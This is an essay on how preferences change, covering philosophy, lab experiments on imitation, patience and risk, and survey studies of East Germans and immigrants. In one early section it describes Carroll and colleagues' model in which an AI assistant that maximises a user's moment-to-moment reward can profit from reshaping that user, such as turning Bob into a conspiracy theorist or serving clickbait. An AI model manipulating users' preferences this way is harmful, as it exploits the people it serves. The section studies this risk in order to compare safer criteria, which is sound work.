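Judging each change by the agent's current preferences works less well when the better life requires giving something up. A girl in a village where girls don't go to school might score staying at home 5 and going to school 2. If she went, she would come to score home 1 and school 8. These preferences are adaptive, but going to school isn't an improvement by her present standard. A weekly reading lesson at a cousin's house might be, and a series of such steps might take her to school. If nobody offers the steps, or if she has learned to refuse even the first, this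 method gives no support to a change that she would later value highly, because it judges every step by preferences that her deprivation helped form.

### Eight criteria and their failures

Her scores are the same as Ruth's. A man whom a sect is trying to recruit, and who would be delighted with it once he joined, could also have these scores. Most people would probably want the girl to go to school and the man to stay away from the sect, so the four numbers can't be all that matters.

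Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this point about a formal model of their own, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent acts step by step, each action affects the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state" θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions of the person whom an artificial assistant serves. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the world:

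T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can get different scores under different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight criteria for choosing what the assistant should do.

| Criterion | Whose scores count | How it can fail |
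|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Any change she finally approves of is a success |
| Initial | Those she starts with | It can hold her to values she would outgrow |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | It can't help her improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
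| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Little but inaction may be left |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| Unanimity | All of them, compared with inaction | Often only inaction passes |

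In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. Under the real-time criterion, the assistant should convert him if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using this criterion, while chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to the criterion based on final preferences.

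The initial criterion would protect Bob only if he started out as his usual self. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would keep him one, and would make him one again if he recovered.

Judging by the initial standard does not always preserve that standard either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him lose that ambition and would keep him writing poems, even though each step would score −10 by his new standard.

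Shortening the period over which the assistant plans can remove some bad influence, because changing a person often takes time to produce a reward. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only an assistant that plans further ahead would take into account the resulting loss of the user's trust.

Ruth's case shows how far the criteria can disagree. Let inaction by her assistant mean that she stays in the city.

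| Criterion | Staying | Moving | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard | 5 | 2 | Stay |
| Final standard | 5 | 8 | Move |
| Unanimity | The baseline | Worse by the original standard (2 against 5), better by the acquired one (8 against 1) | Stay |

Under the final criterion, staying scores 5 rather than 1, because Ruth never acquires the islander's standard if she stays. This criterion compares scores from different scales, so it has the same weakness as the formula for chosen worldviews. If the islander's scores were half as large, moving would score 4, less than staying, and the recommendation would change. Halving a scale doesn't affect the other two criteria, because they compare scores only within a standard.

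By the real-time criterion, whether Ruth should move depends on how many years are counted. Suppose she scores her first year on the island at 2, each later year there at 8, and each year of staying at 5. Moving and staying both total 10 over two years, but over three years moving totals 18 and staying totals 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the unchanged person could get, changing always gives a higher total over a long enough period.

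Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimity criterion, which they call ParetoUD. The assistant may influence someone only if every reward function she could come to have scores the result at least as high as inaction. Among the courses of action that pass this test, it must choose one for which no alternative scores higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. If moving had scored 6 by Ruth's original standard, it would have been the better choice by both standards, and the assistant could have encouraged her to go. But it would have to leave the would-be poet alone.

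This caution favours whatever happens without the assistant. Once Ruth lives on the island and would stay there by default, unanimity rules out bringing her back, because going home would be worse by the islander's standard. The recommendation has reversed, although all four scores are the same. Under the same rule, the assistant should leave the girl in the village at home.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a similar idea without a default. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If we count the choices Ruth would make with either standard, this rule leaves the city and the island unranked. That seems to describe her case more accurately, but it gives an adviser no basis for recommending one over the other.

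Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this kind of caution, which favours inaction, or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They add that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

The four numbers don't include Ruth's view of the change itself. She may prefer the city and still wish she were the kind of person who could love the island. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't express such wishes directly and suggest extending the model. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes using evidence about these wishes to refine rankings like Bernheim and Rangel's. That evidence might distinguish the girl who would like to want an education from the man who fears becoming a believer.

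Von Weizsäcker objects that preferences about preferences bring back the fixed standard that the theory was meant to avoid. The objection holds if nothing can change those higher-level preferences. But a year on the island could also change what Ruth wants to want, and her earlier and later wishes about herself would then conflict, as her scores do.

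## Laboratory experiments on how preferences change

Most experimenters test whether a preference can change by measuring it, giving participants some experience or showing them another person's choices, and then measuring it again. A difference between the two measurements can come from new values, new information, or random measurement error. How to interpret a difference therefore depends largely on what the participants know and whom the experimenters compare them with.

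*On the origin of the reward function* describes an early experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues. Children watched someone attack a doll, and nobody rewarded or punished the attacker. These children were later more likely to attack the doll than children who had watched no one. They may have acquired a new desire, or they may have only copied the movements.

### Three accounts of copying

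Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three explanations of why people copy a choice. Their participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which won points more often than the other. Between their own choices, they sometimes saw another player choose between the same symbols, but never saw what that player won. The three explanations are:

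- decision biasing, in which seeing a choice makes the learner more likely to choose the same way next time, but leaves her estimates of the symbols alone;
- model-based imitation, in which the learner keeps a separate record of what the other player seems to value and consults it when she chooses;
- value shaping, in which the other player's choice raises the learner's own estimate of the chosen symbol, as a win would.

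Value shaping uses the ordinary learning rule, with a 1 in place of the reward:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ(1 − Q(d))

Here d is the symbol the other player chose, and αᵢ is the learning rate for imitation. Suppose a learner's estimates are 0.2 for symbol X and 0.4 for symbol Y, and αᵢ is 0.25. If she sees the other player choose X twice, her estimate of X rises to 0.4 and then to 0.55. She then prefers X until her own results or further observations change her estimates. In the version that fitted best, the symbol the other player did not choose also loses value.

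The first experiment had 24 participants and the second had 44. Participants believed they were watching the person they had come with, but a computer made the choices. It simulated a "skilled" player, who picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time, and an "unskilled" one, who picked it 20 per cent of the time. Each participant in the first experiment saw both players, while each participant in the second saw only one.

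When the other player was skilled, value shaping best described about 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. When the other player was unskilled, a model that ignored that player's choices did best. Najar and colleagues then applied the models to data from 302 people in an earlier study, in which the chances of winning drifted over time. Value shaping was again the best model, though it accounted for only about half of the participants.

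The main evidence against decision biasing is how long the other player's influence lasted. Participants sometimes made several choices of their own in a row. Simulated learners with a decision bias copied the other player less on the second of these choices than on the first, which did not match the participants' behavior. Simulated learners with value shaping came closest to that behavior.

Participants could not see the other player's results, so they needed another way to judge whom to copy. Najar and colleagues suggest that participants trusted a player more when that player agreed with their own estimates. Adding this assumption to the value-shaping model improved its fit in the first two experiments. Watching a skilled player helped modestly. In the second experiment, participants who did so chose correctly 5 percentage points more often than when they played alone, while those who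 watched an unskilled player did 4 points worse.

### Why a copied value need not be a new preference

Najar and colleagues write that under value shaping people would adopt other people's preferences as their own, but their experiment does not show this. Q estimates the reward a symbol will bring, and nothing suggests that participants came to value points differently. The experimenters had also told them that each symbol had the same value for both players, so another player's choice was evidence about which symbol won more often.

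The task could not have detected a change in the utility of outcomes. Najar and colleagues point out that when each trial is a single choice, adding a bonus to an action's reward, raising the action's estimated value, and raising the probability of choosing it all have the same effect. They recommend tasks with several steps.

Suppose a learner watches another player choose between two symbols, one that gives red tokens and one that gives blue, and the other player keeps choosing the symbol that gives red. If the learner then chooses red tokens from a machine that neither of them has used before, she may have come to value red tokens more. If she only chooses the same symbol as the other player, a change in her estimate of that symbol would be enough to explain her choice.

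### Learning how patient someone is

Another person's choice is less informative when the question is a matter of taste, such as whether to take 10 pounds today or 20 pounds in a month. Psychologists often describe such choices with a discount rate k, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as the delay D grows:

present value = amount / (1 + kD)

If a person's hyperbolic discount rate k is 0.05 per day, 20 pounds in 30 days is worth 20 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = 8 pounds to them today, so they take 10 pounds now instead. If k is 0.02, the later payment is worth 12.50 pounds today, so they wait.

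Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, had 27 volunteers make 100 such choices for themselves. The volunteers then chose on behalf of a partner and learned from feedback what the partner would have taken. Finally, they alternated between choosing for themselves and for the partner. The partner was a simulation whose discount rate differed markedly from the volunteer's own. Garvert and colleagues measured

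shift = (own rate afterwards − own rate before) / (partner's rate − own rate before)

with all rates on a logarithmic scale and the partner's rate as the volunteer estimated it. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the volunteer has moved all the way to the partner's rate.

Volunteers' preferences shifted towards their partner's (p = 0.006). This also happened when they knew the partner was a computer, so a wish to fit in with other people probably doesn't fully explain the shift.

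In a control experiment, participants saw the same amounts and delays plotted as a dot on a graph and learned to respond according to the dot's position. Their own discount rates didn't shift (p = 0.55). So repeating someone's responses doesn't seem to be enough to cause a shift, and participants may have to work out what a delayed reward is worth to someone else. But finding a reliable shift in one experiment and none in another is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two.

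In a second study, volunteers learned one partner's preferences before a brain scan and a new partner's during it. One partner's discount rate was higher than the volunteer's own, and the other's was lower. As the volunteers learned about the new partner, their own rates moved towards that partner's, and so did their estimates of the first partner's rate. The change in these estimates is not evidence that the first partner had become more or less patient. Learning about one person seems to have affected the volunteers' judgements about people in general, including themselves.

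The scans fit this interpretation. In the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, the response to valuing rewards for oneself became more like the response to valuing them for the new partner. Volunteers who showed more of this change also tended to shift their own discount rates more (r = 0.54). Garvert and colleagues suggest that most people don't choose to change in this way and are not aware of it.

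Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, gave a similar task to 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with no brain damage. Each participant learned about two other people, usually one more impulsive than the participant and one more patient. A more impulsive person influenced participants with medial prefrontal damage more than those with no brain damage (p = 0.007). The two groups did not differ in how much a more patient person influenced them.

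The more easily influenced group had not learned the other people's preferences better than healthy participants had. They predicted the impulsive person's choices correctly 79 per cent of the time and the patient person's 80 per cent of the time, compared with 81 and 85 per cent for healthy participants. Within the group, accuracy was also unrelated to how far a person's own preferences shifted. So how well people know someone's preferences does not determine how far they adopt them.

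Su and colleagues suggest that part of the damaged area helps people keep their own preferences apart from other people's, though earlier brain-scan research might have led one to expect the damage to make people less open to influence. One of the participants' own choices determined their bonus, so shifting towards a stranger's taste could make them miss out on a reward they would otherwise have preferred.

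Both studies measured the shift soon after participants had learned the other person's preferences, so neither shows whether it lasts a week.

### Caution spreads further than boldness

Observing others can also change people's attitudes to risk. *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences* (Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) combined brain scans with a computational model of people's choices. It found that people become more willing to take risks after observing someone who takes them, and less willing after observing someone cautious. In a talk about the work, *Contagious nature of human risk preference*, Suzuki (2016) traced the shift to how the caudate nucleus, a deep brain region, processes risk. On this account, people may value money as before but respond differently to the risk itself.

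Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, describe attitudes to risk with a utility function for money instead:

utility of a gamble = p × rᵅ

Here p is the probability of winning and r is the prize. Two of the people whom participants observed were simulations, one with α = 0.68 and the other with α = 1.87. Suppose each can choose between a certain 20 and an even chance of 40. By this formula, the gamble is worth 0.80 times as much as the 20 to the first and 1.83 times as much to the second, so the first tends to take the 20 and the second tends to gamble. In the experiment, the first gambled about a quarter of the time and the second about three quarters.

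In Pan and colleagues' first experiment, 40 participants made their own choices before and after watching each of these people. Their choices moved towards those of both people, but further towards those of the cautious one. In a second experiment with 56 participants, a grey mask hid part of the information about the odds in some gambles. Participants' choices again moved towards those of the people they watched, but there was no reliable sign that caution about unknown odds spread more than boldness. Both results held up in preregistered replications with 61 and 62 participants.

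The first experiment gives better evidence of changing preferences than the task with symbols. A pie chart showed participants the exact odds, and they never saw how a gamble turned out, so another person's choice gave them no new information about the gamble. But when a mask hid part of the odds, another person's bold choice could have suggested that the odds were better than they looked.

Even with known odds, participants could have taken the other person's choices as a hint about how to play sensibly. Pan and colleagues also excluded people who predicted those choices no better than chance, so the results apply to people who had paid attention and learned something. Suzuki's account and the utility function both describe someone who has become bolder or more cautious, but they place the change in different parts of the agent.

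### Knowing someone's values without sharing them

The clearest way to separate learning another person's values from adopting them is to measure both. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had participants take turns as choosers and predictors. Choosers picked one of two ways to pay themselves and another person, who had no say. Predictors guessed each choice before seeing it. The four payoffs in each game were random numbers from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁴ = 625 games.

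Stanley and colleagues use the same kind of utility function to describe a person's own preferences, inferred from their choices, and their beliefs about someone else's preferences, inferred from their predictions. The function has weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff, and the discomfort of being ahead or behind.

Suppose a chooser can split the money 4 and 4, or take 5 and leave the other person 1. She weights her own payoff at 0.9 and the other person's at 0.1. The predictor thinks she either doesn't mind being ahead or loses 0.2 utility for each unit she is ahead, and considers the two equally likely.

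| | Value of 4 and 4 | Value of 5 and 1 | Chance that she picks 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind being ahead | 4.0 | 4.6 | 35% |
| She dislikes being ahead | 4.0 | 3.8 | 55% |

The last column uses the exponential rule for noisy learners, so she chooses the better option more often but not always. If she picks the even split, the predictor's belief that she dislikes being ahead rises from 50 to 61 per cent, since 55 / (55 + 35) is about 0.61. The predictor learns something about her values without having to change his own.

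Beliefs and preferences differed in the experiments. Choosers gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as a stranger's, and they disliked being ahead more than being behind. Predictors correctly expected people to be mostly self-interested, but at first they expected people to dislike being behind more. An experimenter who inferred people's preferences from their initial predictions would have wrongly concluded that people disliked being behind more than being ahead.

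Stanley and colleagues set out to measure preferences and beliefs about those preferences. They did not test whether predicting a generous person made anyone more generous, but their method would suit such a test. If participants learned to predict a generous stranger's choices and their own choices stayed the same, they would have learned the stranger's values without adopting them.

### Separating taste from the influence of a group

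Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, estimate how much a person's choices depend on the taste she already has and how much on learning what other people prefer. In their experiment, 174 students in Germany chose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to factual questions. For each task, they made 50 choices alone and then 10 more after seeing what five other participants had chosen. The analysis covers 3,475 of these later choices.

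Dvorak and Fischbacher estimate a person's taste from her answers to related comparisons. Suppose a student is about to choose between paintings A and B while seeing what others chose. Earlier, on her own, she preferred C to A by 0.8 and B to C by 0.4, where 1 is the strongest possible preference. She should therefore prefer B to A by (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. If the same calculation with a fourth painting in place of C gives 0.2, the estimate is the average of the two results, 0.4. Because she never chose between A and B on her own, she can't repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent.

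The model then adds an intrinsic part and a social part:

utility of an option = λ × intrinsic value + f × log(share of people expected to choose it) + chance

The number λ is the weight on the student's own taste, and f describes how she responds to other people. If f is 0, she ignores them, and if f is negative, she avoids what is popular. If f is above 1, she is a conformist in a strict sense, because a majority affects her more than in proportion to its size.

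For the paintings, the average estimates were about 5.1 for λ and 1.2 for f. For the questions, they were 2.9 and 2.6. Suppose a student prefers one option by 0.4, but four of the five other people choose the other option. She had no idea beforehand which would be more popular. If her initial guess counts as one imaginary person on each side, she now expects two people in seven to share her preference.

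| | Chance of choosing her preferred option, ignoring others | After seeing that four of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 88% | 71% |
| Questions | 76% | 23% |

Real participants were probably a little more stubborn than this, because they tended to expect others to share their preferences. Dvorak and Fischbacher found that a model combining taste and social influence predicted choices much better than a model with only one of them.

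The estimate of f cannot show that people value agreeing with others for its own sake, although the term "social utility" suggests that they do. On a factual question, participants may conform because five other people's answers are evidence about which answer is right. In some sessions, an evaluator who saw only the six choices could pick one participant to gain or lose 10 euros. With paintings, the threat of a loss made participants conform more, and the prospect of a gain made them conform less. This behavior makes sense even if their tastes didn't change, because standing out makes a participant more likely to be picked.

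The experiment also measures intrinsic taste only before students receive the social information, so it can't show whether a student who then chooses a popular painting has come to like it more. When Dvorak and Fischbacher simulate larger groups over 100 rounds, they assume that intrinsic preferences stay fixed, and they stress that their data can't test this assumption.

### Liking what one has chosen

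The oldest experiments on the outcome channel measure liking before and after a choice. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate eight household articles, including a toaster and a portable radio. Most then chose one of two articles to keep, and later they rated all eight again. The chosen article's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading".

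Brehm explained the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who picks the toaster still thinks the radio was good too, and she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't. If this is right, people come to want what they have, as theories of adaptive preferences predict.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that spreading can appear when nobody's preferences have changed, although researchers had for decades taken it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. This happens because ratings contain errors and people's choices reveal tastes that the first ratings missed.

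Suppose a person's true liking for each poster is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and her first rating is 1 point too high or too low. The experimenter offers her two posters that she rated 5. She takes the one she really likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. Her second ratings also have errors, but on average they equal her true liking.

| True liking for the two posters | How often | Average second rating of the chosen poster | Average second rating of the rejected poster |
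|---|---|---|---|
| One is 6, the other 4 | 50% | 6 | 4 |
| Both are 6 | 25% | 6 | 6 |
| Both are 4 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The chosen poster seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, although the person likes both exactly as much as she did at the start. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of this false change more precise but would not remove the error.

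Adding a comparison group who receive an article without choosing it, as some of Brehm's participants did, doesn't solve the problem. The experimenter learns nothing about people's tastes by giving them an article, so their ratings should show no spreading even if choosing has no effect on preferences.

To solve this problem, Chen and Risen have a comparison group rate the items twice before choosing, so the choice can't cause any spreading between the two ratings. In the poster example, this group would also show a spread of 1 point. If choosing changes liking, people who choose after the first rating but before the second should show more spreading than this group. Chen and Risen supported their proof with two experiments, in which spreading appeared even when people chose after both ratings.

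The studies of patience largely avoid mistaking regression to the mean for social influence, because the experimenters decide whether each participant's partner is more or less patient. A participant whose first discount rate came out too high by chance will tend to have a lower rate the second time. This drop won't look like social influence on average if half of the partners are more patient and half less.

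Chen and Risen had shown that the usual measure was faulty, which left open whether choosing ever changes preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan removed any influence of existing tastes on the choice. They told participants that two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one. In fact only meaningless symbols appeared, and the experimenters revealed the supposed choice afterwards. Participants then raised their rating of the destination they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice.

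Later studies mostly support the claim that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the error that Chen and Risen found. They report a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

The blind choice rules out old tastes as the cause of the shift in ratings, but it is less clear whether people's tastes change or only their beliefs about those tastes. Someone who believes that she picked Greece over Thailand without seeing either name may conclude that she must have liked Greece more all along. She would then be like the shopper who had never tried a banana, learning about a taste she thinks she already has, except that her evidence is false.

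### Looking down on success after a failure

Adaptive preference also includes wanting less of what one can't get. In *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent report six experiments with 1,304 participants in all. Typically, participants did a practice round of a test and received good or bad feedback at random. They then predicted how happy a top score in the next round would make them. Those who received bad feedback predicted less happiness than those who received good feedback.

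The feedback was random, so the groups should not have differed beforehand in how much they cared about doing well. The prediction could still have reflected a sincere change in what the person wanted, an attempt to protect their pride, or a mistake. The experimenters then gave everyone a top score to find out how people would feel about succeeding. Participants who had first failed were about as happy as those who had done well from the start, although they had expected to be less happy.

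Failure therefore seems to have changed how much people expected to enjoy success rather than how much they actually enjoyed it. That expectation can still affect behavior, because people decide what to pursue partly by predicting how they will feel. A student who expects little pleasure from a good result may stop trying and never find out that she would have enjoyed it.

The experiments took place within a single session, and the participants had little to lose by failing. Someone who has spent years building a life around other goals might actually enjoy the original goal less.

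### Money and agreement in one task

In most of these experiments, either people's own outcomes or other people's choices could change their preferences, but not both. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, come closest to manipulating both. They also test whether agreeing with other people is itself a reward.

Participants gambled online in groups of three. In each round, all three chose between the same two shapes at the same time, then saw one another's choices and what each shape paid. Both payoffs came from the same distribution, so neither shape paid more on average. A coloured background then appeared behind both shapes. For example, one colour appeared after rounds in which a participant won and the other two had chosen the same shape as her, and another appeared after rounds in which she won and both had chosen the other shape.

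If agreement is a reward, some of the pleasure should rub off on the colours that go with it, just as people may grow fond of a song that was playing when they had good news. If people merely copy each other, agreement should affect their choice of shape but not their liking for a colour. Mauter and Liljeholm's model of agreement as a reward is

V ← V + α(money + γ × agreement − V)

where γ is the value of agreeing. In the competing model, only money counts as a reward, and a separate term moves people towards the choices they observe.

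The first study analysed 119 people. After a losing round, they were more likely to stay with a shape if both others had chosen it than if both had chosen the alternative (p = 0.02), though the effect was small. Their ratings of a colour changed depending on whether it went with winning or losing, but not on whether the others had agreed. The copying model fitted their choices better than the reward model did. Adding a reward for agreement to the copying model did not improve the fit.

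The second study had 240 participants, half of whom played for a charity. The copying model again performed best, and agreement still didn't make colours more attractive. Money affected the colour ratings only among people playing for themselves.

Liking a colour is a minor preference, but it is closer to a taste than an estimate of which symbol wins is. In this task, people's own winnings changed which colours they liked, whereas other people's choices affected their behaviour without changing their liking for the colours.

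That contrast may not hold everywhere. The participants were strangers who met only on a screen, and none of them risked being mocked or left out. Mauter and Liljeholm also let agreement depend on what the three players chose, whereas chance decided which shape paid more.

The two channels may also affect each other. When participants in the second study chose between coloured shapes, they preferred colours that went with winning only if they had won while both of the others disagreed with them. Mauter and Liljeholm suspect that people enjoy being right, but enjoy it less when everyone else is right too. If so, what someone learns to like from her own success depends partly on what others did.

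## Field studies of preferences after social and economic change

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake and went home the same day. Surveys can reach people whose experience lasted decades. A woman from Leipzig who was 60 when East and West Germany reunited in 1990, for example, had spent 45 years under Communism, which affected her job, her news and her pension. But the researchers can't control who grows up in Leipzig and who in Hamburg, or what people in either city earn and believe.

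Suppose Karin, who was 40 and living in Leipzig at reunification, tells an interviewer in 1997 that the state should provide for the unemployed, and her cousin in Hamburg disagrees. Karin may value security more than he does, which would be a difference in their standards of evaluation. She may also believe that private insurers are unreliable, or she may be out of work and need the benefits. And if people who wanted less from the state had left Leipzig years earlier, the two cities could differ without anyone's preferences having changed.

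### How institutions might change people

A review by the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) offers a way to tell a new preference from a response to incentives. An internalised preference should still influence people in situations unlike the one where they acquired it. Someone who cooperates with colleagues only for a team bonus will stop when she moves to a firm without one, but she may continue if she has come to value cooperation.

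Bowles lists five ways in which markets and other economic institutions may shape preferences:

- they affect how people understand a choice, so that people choose differently in a market than elsewhere even when the options are the same;
- they offer rewards that can change people's motives, because people also want to feel competent and in charge of their lives;
- they influence who deals with whom and for how long, and so whether norms such as guarding one's reputation pay off;
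- they set the tasks people do, which can shape their values and personality;
- they change child-rearing, schooling and other ways in which people acquire values.

Bowles uses "preference" broadly, to include habits and the way someone interprets a situation. A trader who bargains at work and shares at home might therefore count as having different preferences in the two places, even if she judges outcomes by the same standard in both.

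He thought most of these effects were plausible and consistent with substantial evidence, but that the evidence for few of them would "convince a confirmed skeptic". He also complained that many famous writers on capitalism and culture had matched economies to values without explaining how one produced the other.

The psychologist Leon Festinger expected a factory worker promoted to foreman to adopt the opinions of other foremen quite rapidly. He attributed this to cognitive dissonance, since the new foreman gives orders. But the foreman could also have picked up the opinions from his new colleagues. A researcher who found the change in a survey would not know which explanation was right.

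### Germany after reunification

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared what East and West Germans wanted from the state after reunification. A long-running household survey asked people in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for families, the old, the sick, the unemployed and people who need care. The five possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the two most favourable to the state as support for state provision. The data included about 11,400 responses from the western sample and 7,000 from the eastern one.

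In 1997, people who had lived in East Germany before reunification were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to support state provision, depending on the question, than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs, education and families. Over the next five years the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace it would close between 20 and 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that about two thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their views, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

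The gap between East and West Germans in support for state provision was larger among generations that had spent longer under Communism in the East. East Germans born after 1975, who had lived under Communism only as children and teenagers, were 3 to 11 percentage points more likely to support state provision than West Germans of the same generation. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, the difference was 21 to 49 points. Age alone doesn't explain this, because older West Germans tended to be less supportive of state provision than younger ones.

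Circumstances explain part of the East-West gap. The East was poorer, and people in poorer regions gain more from redistribution. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for the public money flowing into each German state, the gap shrank by about a quarter on average. Accounting for a household's own likelihood of receiving government transfers made almost no difference.

Differences in beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation. East Germans were 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determined their possibilities in life, and people who agreed wanted more from the state. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people who gave the same answer about social conditions, the gap in how much East and West Germans wanted from the state was only slightly smaller. But that question doesn't cover beliefs about how well state and private provision work. Karin may have seen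 the state pay pensions for decades and never seen a private insurer pay a claim. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if some eastern policies had worked better, West Germans would want them too, except where the two groups have different information, as Karin and her cousin might.

Selection is another worry. About 3 million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, out of a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. If they left because they disliked an intrusive state, those who stayed would have been more favourable to it from the start. But the gap narrowed within the same individuals, which Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue would not have happened if selection were its only cause. Their argument is good, but selection could still account for part of the gap.

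The forecast that the gap between East and West Germans would close in one or two generations now looks too optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added survey answers from 2017 and found that East Germans still wanted more from the state 27 years after reunification. The gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. The gap on support for the sick had narrowed by 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points, and would take another 98 years to close at that pace.

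Between 2002 and 2017, West Germans became more favourable to state provision on all five questions, and East Germans did too on every question except the one about the unemployed. A narrowing gap therefore doesn't always mean that East Germans were giving up what they had learned under Communism.

Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also looked at people born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived under Communism. Those whose parents came from the East were more favourable to the state than those whose parents came from the West, wherever they lived. Parents' and children's views were strongly correlated. These results fit the social channel and resemble Bisin and Verdier's model, in which parents pass on their own values, although parents can also pass on beliefs.

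For the older generation, the study design can't separate imitation from shared experience. Older East Germans had used state services, gone to state schools and watched state television, and so had most of the people they might have copied. The 7 per cent of East Germans in the sample who had moved to the West had new neighbours to copy, and their views were less than half as far from West German views as those of people who had stayed. This isn't clear evidence of imitation, because those who moved were also 11 years younger on average and may have wanted less from the state before they left.

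### Immigrants and their countries of birth

In Germany, the people who had lived under a different system were all from one country. Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, point out that this makes it hard to know whether indoctrination, the surrounding culture or some other part of East German life had the effect. They used the European Social Survey to study immigrants from 32 countries, living in many different ones. Their equation is, in essence,

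own view = β × average view in country of birth + personal characteristics + effect of country of residence

Luttmer and Singhal measure immigrants' support for redistribution on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more support. They estimate that β, the coefficient on the average view in an immigrant's country of origin, is 0.34. So if two otherwise similar immigrants live in Sweden, and one comes from a country that averages 4 and the other from one that averages 3, we would expect their views to differ by about a third of a point. This effect is about as large as that of household income.

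A β of zero would mean that immigrants' views no longer depended on where they came from. β would be close to 1 if immigrants were typical of their birth countries and kept their views unchanged. Emigrants may have been unusual before they left, and nobody asked them about their views then, so the estimate doesn't establish that they gave up two thirds of the views they brought with them. The design provides better evidence that some influence of the birth country lasts after people move than of how much their views have changed.

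Luttmer and Singhal compare people living in the same country and account for income, education and work, so current circumstances don't explain the result well. Selective migration could still matter if, for example, people who expected to need help chose generous countries. Luttmer and Singhal argue that using many destinations limits this problem, because migrants probably select themselves differently for each one. They also find that immigrants from countries with more support for redistribution are more likely to vote for parties that favour it, so the differences aren't limited to survey answers.

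The effect of an immigrant's birth country might reflect beliefs, if newcomers are slow to learn how their new country works. In a test of this explanation, the effect was still strong among immigrants who had lived in their new country for more than 20 years. It was two thirds as large among people born in the country of residence to an immigrant parent.

These results are evidence against explanations based on slow learning about the new country, but not against all explanations based on beliefs. A father who thinks the rich mostly owe their money to connections can teach that to his daughter, who may then support redistribution without valuing equality more than her classmates do. Luttmer and Singhal define culture as the "customary beliefs and values" that a group hands down, so their study doesn't separate beliefs from values. It also doesn't identify which dimensions of culture affect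 people's views on equality and redistribution, a question that Hammar (2021) notes researchers have paid less attention to.

The children help to separate imitation from shared experience. They never lived under the institutions of their parent's birth country, so experience of those institutions can't have shaped their views. They probably learned their views from their parents or others with the same background. Among the immigrants, the effect seemed stronger for those who were less assimilated. Contact with natives may have changed the views of the more assimilated immigrants, or people who already shared the natives' views may have found it easier to fit in.

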